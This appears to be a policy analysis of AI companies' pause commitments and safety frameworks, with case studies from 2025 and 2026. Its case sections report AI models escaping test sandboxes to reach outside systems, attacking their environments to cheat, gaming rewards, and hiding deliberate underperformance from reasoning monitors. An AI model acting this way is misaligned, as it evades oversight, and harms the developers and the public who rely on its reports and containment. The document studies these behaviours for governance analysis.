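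This kind of trigger takes effect only after the company has failed several times. That may be acceptable for a filter that sometimes goes down, but not for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe the first time a safeguard fails. The ban on liquid waste in salt domes is a better guide for such a model. Under a similar rule, a developer would not be allowed to release the model until an outside body had confirmed that the safeguards worked, so nobody would have to order a pause.

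## Why did Anthropic withdraw its unilateral pause commitment, and can a pause depend on rivals?

Anthropic withdrew the commitment mainly because its leaders doubted that stopping alone would make the world safer. The commitment also pressured staff to conclude that the company's models were not yet dangerous. A pause can depend on rivals if each company can check what the others are doing and no careless company is close behind. Anthropic still promises to delay its most advanced models in two situations that depend on rivals, but it will often lack the evidence to tell whether either applies.

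### How the exception grew

Anthropic made its 2023 promise to pause in version 1.0 of the RSP. Under a footnote in that version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' language models had become dangerous too. This restriction was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was the extreme emergency described earlier.

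Version 2.0, which Anthropic adopted in October 2024, explained in more detail what the company would do if the safeguards for a dangerous model were late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as switching users to a weaker model for certain subjects. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was ready.

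A footnote to the same version's rule on amending the policy widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add only a little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

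Suppose a rival released a model without filters that could guide novices through making a biological weapon. Anthropic's 2023 policy still required the company to hold back a similar model until its own filters were ready. About a year later, in October 2024, Anthropic changed the policy so that the rival's release could justify releasing its own model with weaker filters, as long as the company acknowledged the danger and pressed for regulation.

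Few readers would have noticed this, because Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still opened by calling it Anthropic's "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. Anthropic therefore removed the rule before it needed to use its exception.

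Anthropic gave up its promise to have stronger safeguards ready for more dangerous models, but it did not lower the safeguards it already had. In April 2026 it clarified that it might also pause in situations its policy doesn't list, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That describes an intention, and nobody could show that the company had failed to follow it.

Williams and Freund point out that the starting position has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because the starting requirements then stay in place, and those are now the weaker ones.

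### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky helped METR design the first policies of this kind, and he led the work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He wanted these policies to make companies prepare, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal.

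Karnofsky's first complaint was that the later targets were out of reach. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher capability levels, but people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then without halting development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

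Anthropic made the same point in its announcement, citing a RAND report that found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Impossible targets also failed to motivate people. According to Karnofsky, staff preparing for the higher levels could either try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He compared this to a 5K race, which he would run faster if he were trying to beat his own record rather than the world record.

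The pause commitment also put pressure on Anthropic to find that none of its models had crossed the higher thresholds, because finding that one had would have required the company to stop or slow down alone, a serious setback for the company. Karnofsky felt similar pressure to conclude that its safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but no one can yet show that it is high. A cautious policy requires the developer to act once it enters this zone, but governments and rivals will probably act only when someone shows that the risk is high, which may take much longer. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research that included a large randomized trial,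 Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Suppose a developer can't rule out a danger in January 2027 and can't demonstrate it until January 2029. If it pauses in January 2027, it spends two years trying to persuade others without convincing evidence. Karnofsky expected that in the current political climate such a company would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also thought that the leader of a race is best placed to propose a draw, so a company that fell behind by pausing might have less influence over any later agreement.

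The evidence for a grey zone is good, at least in biology, where the laboratory trial described earlier was inconclusive. But the argument shows only that an early pause is a poor way to persuade others. A pause also prevents the company's own model from causing harm, whether or not it convinces anyone. To dismiss that benefit, Anthropic must also claim that its rivals would create much the same danger anyway.

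Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He doesn't want to commit to a pause in advance because the decision would depend on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence convincing, and both are hard to write into a rule.

### What the old promise achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy with some real improvements, most clearly in protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. He believes Anthropic's defenses against users getting help with chemical and biological weapons are stronger than they would have been without something very like the RSP.

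Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen for dangerous content largely because the policy required robust protection. Deploying them then took cooperation across the company. Engineers had to build them into the products and keep running costs low, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks many such projects fail because only some of the people involved treat them as important. A public goal backed by leadership gave everyone the same priority.

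He was less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. A commenter on his post also doubted the result. After only about five hours of thought, the commenter estimated that someone could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security team and limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal large files such as model weights. But staff disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorized access. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

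Writing reports also helped. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it considered them sufficient. After that, when staff proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is the best evidence so far that a duty to explain can restrain a developer before outsiders read the explanation, but it comes from a supporter of the new policy, which relies heavily on such duties.

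Anthropic also credits the policy with influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. None of this required Anthropic to pause, but it all happened while the commitment to pause was in place, so we can't tell from it how much the commitment contributed.

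### The objections

Most critics accept at least part of Karnofsky's case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, the company now offers only "statements of intent".

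Part of the complaint is about what Anthropic's staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, as Ulysses was bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still answer for breaking its word.

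Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the change came about because the company had wrongly expected the political environment to be more favorable to coordination by this point.

Williams and Freund note that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and fear that these companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Karnofsky replies that he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long on its own, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He thinks dropping the promise when it came due would have been far worse, because other companies would have learned that they could discard a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

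Withdrawing the commitment may also weaken the pressure to prepare. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model in defiance of a pause commitment would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't cause the same reaction. Karnofsky admits that "the company may have to stop training new models" is a stronger incentive than embarrassment and a bad performance review. He hopes more realistic goals will make up for the weaker threat but calls this an open question.

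Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Williams and Freund describe this as grading its own homework. They suggest some inexpensive extra commitments, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring Board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level.

Karnofsky explains why Anthropic was slow to promise outside review. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and speak with great authority, and Anthropic would struggle to answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. Few organizations have both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic's staff, many of whom have friends in AI safety groups or might donate to them. He agrees that outside review should ideally be required starting at a lower level of capability.

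Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more positively, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

### What Anthropic gave up if it could always waive the promise

Anthropic could always amend its policy with its Board's approval, and from October 2024 it also had the exception for careless rivals. This weakens the objection that withdrawing the commitment removed a reliable check on AI development. If there was only a one in ten chance that Anthropic would have paused, withdrawing the promise removed at most a tenth of the protection that a certain pause would have given. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than others partly for this reason.

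But Karnofsky's own account suggests that the promise had some force. If Anthropic could have waived it without consequence, nobody would have felt enormous pressure to avoid triggering it. A waiver would probably have been easy to write but humiliating to publish. The prospect of humiliation encouraged staff to prepare safeguards, but it also tempted them to misjudge the evidence. Anthropic reduced both effects by withdrawing the promise.

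The loss of trust doesn't depend on the policy's wording. People whom senior staff told that a commitment was firm have a fair complaint when it turns out not to be, even if a footnote allowed for the change. Employees who compared the policy to being tied to a mast should have mentioned that the company could change it.

Going back to the old policy wouldn't resolve the complaint about self-grading, because under version 2.0 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could have addressed the complaint by keeping the pause and letting an outside body decide when it applied. This would have relieved the pressure on staff without removing the threat of a pause, though Karnofsky's doubts about finding a suitable reviewer would apply even more strongly to a body with the power to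 stop the company.

Mowshowitz identifies a more substantial change. The 2024 exception applied only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, but Anthropic can now pass most thresholds first, without the safeguards it recommends. The argument that rivals would create the danger anyway is weakest for the leading company, because no rival has created it yet. The leader can only predict that others soon will, and its own release may encourage them to move faster.

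### When Anthropic would still wait for its rivals

An appendix to the current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two in the table apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those past its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
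| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay development and release until it matches or exceeds those competitors' protection, as far as it can tell |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

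To know that it is in the lead, Anthropic would need reliable information about the unreleased models of every serious competitor. Public releases and test scores are a poor guide, because a rival's best model may still be in training or in use only by its own staff.

The commitment on strong safety measures requires even more, because Anthropic must know both who is close to building such a model and whether each of them has a good argument that it is safe. Much of that argument would concern security and internal monitoring, which companies have reasons to keep secret. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic achieved strong protection against misaligned models, it would publish its evidence or offer it privately to the relevant companies. Those companies would have to do the same for Anthropic to judge their safety.

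Upleveling is the easiest of these commitments to check, because a competitor may publish a better filter or describe it in a technical paper, and Anthropic can then estimate what it would cost to copy. It is also the only one that covers models below the automated-research threshold, and it doesn't require a delay.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, before its safeguards are ready, and has two competitors. If it knows that both are a year behind, it must wait. If one will finish in April with excellent safeguards and the other is a year behind, Anthropic must match the first company's safeguards before it goes ahead. But if the second company will also finish in April and has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, even though the overall danger is greatest in this case.

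This follows from the theory behind version 3.0 that a careful company achieves little by stopping while a careless one continues. It also means that a rival can end Anthropic's delay by catching up, even if Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready.

When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic promises only to use its best judgment. Karnofsky explained that he didn't want a rule requiring the company to pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors, because that might force it into a very costly step that nobody thought was wise. He described the appendix as a way to signal intentions, not a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

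### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses compare

The clause on rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much like Anthropic's old exception but has stricter conditions. Before lowering its own requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other company's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

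The requirement to remain more protective limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but a careless rival can make that limit very low. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI were at 80 when a competitor released a similar model at 20, this condition would let OpenAI drop to 21. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to 21 too, but they couldn't then undercut one another. The condition on overall risk might stop the decline much sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

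Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some protections do society much less good unless all the relevant companies adopt them, so it presented these protections as recommendations to the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its industry recommendations.

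| Policy | What a rival must have done | What the developer may do | What it owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scaled up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and, where possible, make the case in public |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passed a threshold, or nearly so, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
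| OpenAI, 2025 | Developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements for that kind of risk | Announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Failed to adopt similar protections | Not adopt some of the protections it recommends | No specific duty in the clause |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, except in the situations in its appendix | Go ahead without the safeguards it recommends to the industry | Report the risk, with the approval of its Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

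OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check, because they can compare OpenAI's safeguards with those of a named competitor. But every clause that lets a developer relax its standards also lets that developer decide whether its rivals have been careless enough to justify doing so.

### When "I pause if you pause" works

An example shows what a conditional promise can achieve. Companies A and B are each deciding whether to pause training a dangerous model. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, and higher is better.

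| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies like a joint pause best. If each promises to pause as long as the other does, and each can see what the other does, both can get a payoff of 4. But they would also keep their promises if both continued development, because neither would have met the other's condition. Somebody has to initiate the pause, for instance by naming a date on which both will pause.

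A weakness of Anthropic's commitment on strong safety measures is that it applies only once competitors already have good protection. If every developer adopted the same commitment before any had such protection, they could all go ahead without breaking it.

Now suppose that A can't see inside B and believes there is a probability p that B will really pause. A's average score is 4p if it pauses and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it continues. Pausing is better only when p is more than two thirds. If A is 60 percent sure that B will pause, it expects 2.4 from pausing and 2.6 from continuing, so it continues even though both companies want to stop. If inspectors could raise A's confidence to 90 percent, pausing would be worth 3.6 and continuing 2.9.

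Verification is even more important if getting ahead alone is very profitable. Suppose a company that continues while the other pauses gets 5 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A promise alone won't hold, but early detection can make cheating unattractive. If the scores are monthly and the pause is meant to last a year, an honest company gets 4 a month, or 48 in total. A company that cheats from the start gets 5 a month until the other notices and resumes, and 2 a month after that. If detection takes d months, the cheating company gets 24 + 3d, which is more than 48 only if detection takes more than eight months. If the head start gave a lasting advantage, cheating would have to be detected sooner.

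Even if A and B trust each other completely, a third company can undermine their agreement to pause. Suppose company C is six months behind them and won't stop. If A and B pause for nine months, C will end up three months ahead. To avoid falling behind, A and B would have to keep the pause shorter than their lead or bring C into the agreement.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's industry because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, no promise from the leaders would persuade such a company to stop, and something else would have to restrain it. But his argument is stronger against long pauses than short ones, and it depends on how far behind those companies are.

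### Making everyone wait

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei described legislation to deal with these problems. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

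David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. This is a real risk because rules that a large company can easily afford may keep smaller competitors out. But a law would provide much of what the companies' own promises lack. It would set when every company must stop, so none would have to go first, and evaluators inside each company could check that it had stopped. A company couldn't drop its obligation by pointing to a careless competitor, because the competitor would have to stop too.

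That holds only for companies subject to the law. If the leaders were six months ahead of a foreign company that doesn't stop, they would still be ahead after a wait of up to 90 days. But the wait would recur with each much stronger model, and two 90-day waits would use up the whole lead if work on the next model stopped completely each time.

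## What did AI developers do when their own thresholds were reached?

When models reached or approached dangerous levels, developers usually paused training or delayed a release for a few weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, and released its first model at the Critical level 27 days after warning that the model might reach that level. Anthropic had its stronger safeguards ready when it needed them in May 2025, so it didn't have to wait. In 2026 it twice held back releases even though no clear rule required it to. Developers can therefore pause without a binding promise, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves and is too limited to show how much difference a promise makes.

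### Anthropic, May 2025: safeguards ready in time

Under its RSP at the time, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below that threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it.

After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it didn't conclude that it had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one trial, described in the model's system card, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

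Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes them as overlapping protections that may each be imperfect but together stop most threats. Anthropic reported no delay to the release.

It is harder to establish how much the classifiers cost Anthropic to run. A research version, which the company had described that January, added about 24 percent to the computation needed to run a model, and the deployed version may have added less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that if the company could constrain itself without taking an economic hit, the rest of the industry might follow.

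The policy clearly drove Anthropic's actions in this case. It set the threshold and gave staff a reason to build the classifiers beforehand, as Karnofsky's account confirms, and the filtering improved as a result. But Anthropic also relaxed part of the policy's security requirement eight days before the release, when version 2.2 took effect. That version no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process model weights.

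The case also didn't test the fallback, because Anthropic never had to choose between its safeguards and its launch date. A few weeks later, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) warned that models had begun to approach the companies' thresholds and that someone would have to start refusing releases.

### Anthropic, spring 2026: a restricted release

The first well-known refusal to release a model to the public concerned hacking, which none of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers. Anthropic found before release that its Mythos model could identify and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company considered the model too dangerous for the general public.

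In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in critical software. In late May, Anthropic announced "swift progress" on safeguards. On June 9, according to The Next Web, it gave the general public Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, remained restricted.

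Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, but hasn't said how much they were worth. Its RSP didn't require this, since in February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and it had never had a threshold for hacking. Fear of being blamed for a wave of attacks, or of government intervention, could have been enough reason. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government restricted even Fable soon after its release.

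### OpenAI, August 2026: Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's case is the best documented, but it is also the hardest to interpret because two events occurred at about the same time. In July, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved. On August 6, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

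OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach that level. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and to have sufficient safeguards before release.

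OpenAI announced its finding the next day. Its posts from August and September allow a fairly exact account of what it stopped:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet; restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly |
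| Two weeks, exact dates unclear | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Still holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra training and evaluation jobs |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release; still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
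| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The pause was partial. Work on Astra that met the new security rules continued throughout, as did smaller-scale training, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development, but the word used in the framework is "halt".

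There are at least two ways to reconcile them. The duty to halt might not yet have applied on August 7, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it made the designation public on September 1, it also considered the safeguards good enough. Alternatively, the duty applied but lasted only until OpenAI specified the new controls, which it began to do immediately. On either reading, the strictest fallback in any of OpenAI's policies never required a complete stop.

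### What the monitoring cost

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI said the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a company's computing, the monitoring would add about 6 percent to the total.

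Even so, it is a substantial continuing cost, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extended similar monitoring to all outside customers' use of Astra with tools. The pauses and the engineering also delayed OpenAI's research, though the company published no estimate of the delay. The safeguards can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

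### The conditions for releasing Astra

To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: people using the model for serious attacks, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. For the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI relied on separate filters to catch those. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. In the terms used earlier, this was a substitute safeguard.

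To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave the models very difficult tasks in a simulated environment and left them opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, with the July incident in mind. A model may behave differently in situations nobody thought to simulate.

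On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in its second layer of defense. Some of the monitors depend on reading the model's written reasoning, which Astra controls better than Sol does and where it is less likely to reveal incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to do badly in evaluations, it could do so undetected. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do this but not how often it would do so unprompted. The finding also matters for the trigger, because a developer that relies on capability tests could miss that a model has crossed a threshold if the model deliberately does badly.

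OpenAI judged that the remaining risk was acceptable, and no outsider had to agree.

### Policy or incident?

The Preparedness Framework explains OpenAI's special security rules for Astra, the conditions for release and probably the announcement of August 7. It does not explain the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered OpenAI's latest models generally. OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which exposed an operational failure. According to Constantin, the monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

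Pressure from employees may also have contributed to the pauses. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

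The government may also have affected the timing. An executive order from early June asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. If OpenAI did this with Astra, it might have spent much of August waiting anyway.

Anthropic had similar incidents that summer but had made no general promise to pause. On July 30, it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cases during outside testing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by August 31, with new monitoring that blocks an attempted escape before the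 model can carry it out.

OpenAI and Anthropic had made very different promises, but both paused some of the same kind of training for a few weeks after similar embarrassments. That suggests the incidents mattered more than the wording of either policy. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day and described its training pause while its largest run was still on hold. Anthropic revealed its own pauses only at the end of August, after saying on August 14 that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Anthropic's two statements may be consistent, since the first was about whether overall risk called for a pause and the second was about particular training environments. Still, a reader in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had paused any training.

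Anthropic had also stopped some work less visibly before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. No capability threshold triggered any of this. The conditions for returning were arguably stricter than any of the RSP's current provisions on delay, although Anthropic set and applied them privately.

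### Anthropic, November 2026: a pause with no fixed end

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitment, Amodei announced that the company was holding back new models. News reports ran several decisions together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, attached the six weeks to the release, but they apply to training. There were three separate delays:

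- Release: Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. It gave no date.
- Internal use: it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- Training: it put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress.

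Anthropic delayed the training so that it could better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later models.

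The current RSP did not clearly require any of this. Its promises to delay depend on rivals and on a model having passed the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic did not claim that either condition applied. The closest requirement is to keep filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the first ones, but Amodei described a higher standard for more capable models and did not report a failure to meet the old one. In the same essay, he called Anthropic's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, so the company had not made the pause a rule.

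Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause on new model releases. The company has published no score that they must reach, and no outside body has to confirm that they perform well enough. As a result, nobody could show that a new release broke the company's commitment.

Amodei argued that the six-week training delay is substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

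Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price is weak evidence, and some buyers may have taken the announcement as a hint that the unreleased models were very powerful. But the rise is at least a sign that a short pause doesn't have to be the commercial disaster that people tended to assume when they argued for withdrawing the old commitment.

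The decision may have had several causes. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day it went public, and a coalition of critics had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. There were also rumors that Anthropic's models had found ways to defeat encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model would have an obvious reason to want better filters before selling access to it, whatever its policy required. Nothing published so far connects these findings to the decision.

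### Google, 2025: the report that came late

The cases so far concern large, expensive duties, but Google also fell short on a much cheaper one. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases, covering their safety tests and the models' limitations. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments.

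On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety test results. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already carried out safety tests. She said Google regarded the release as experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

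Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model, and a fuller one 12 days later. Writing the card would have been a very small burden compared with holding back the model, and Google faced no formal penalty for the delay. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

Google's explanation has some merit, because a company can learn from a limited trial before it writes a final report. But within days of the launch, anyone could use the model in the free Gemini app, so the label "experimental" reflected Google's intentions more than the public's actual exposure. By treating the launch as something short of a release, Google in effect denied that its commitment had been triggered. The missing information was also relevant to safety, since Google's later documentation showed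 that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which is set below the level at which Google's policy calls for stronger protection.

### Did the promises make the difference?

| Case | What the developer's policy or promise required | What it held back | How long | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards before release | Nothing | No delay | Policy |
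| Google, 2025 | A report on each significant release | Only the report | 22 days | Google's reading of "experimental" |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Nothing specific to hacking | General release of Mythos | About two months | The company's own judgment |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | A halt until safeguards were specified; no release until they were sufficient | Astra's release, some training and some internal use | 27 days from warning to release; two weeks for much of the training | Security incident and policy |
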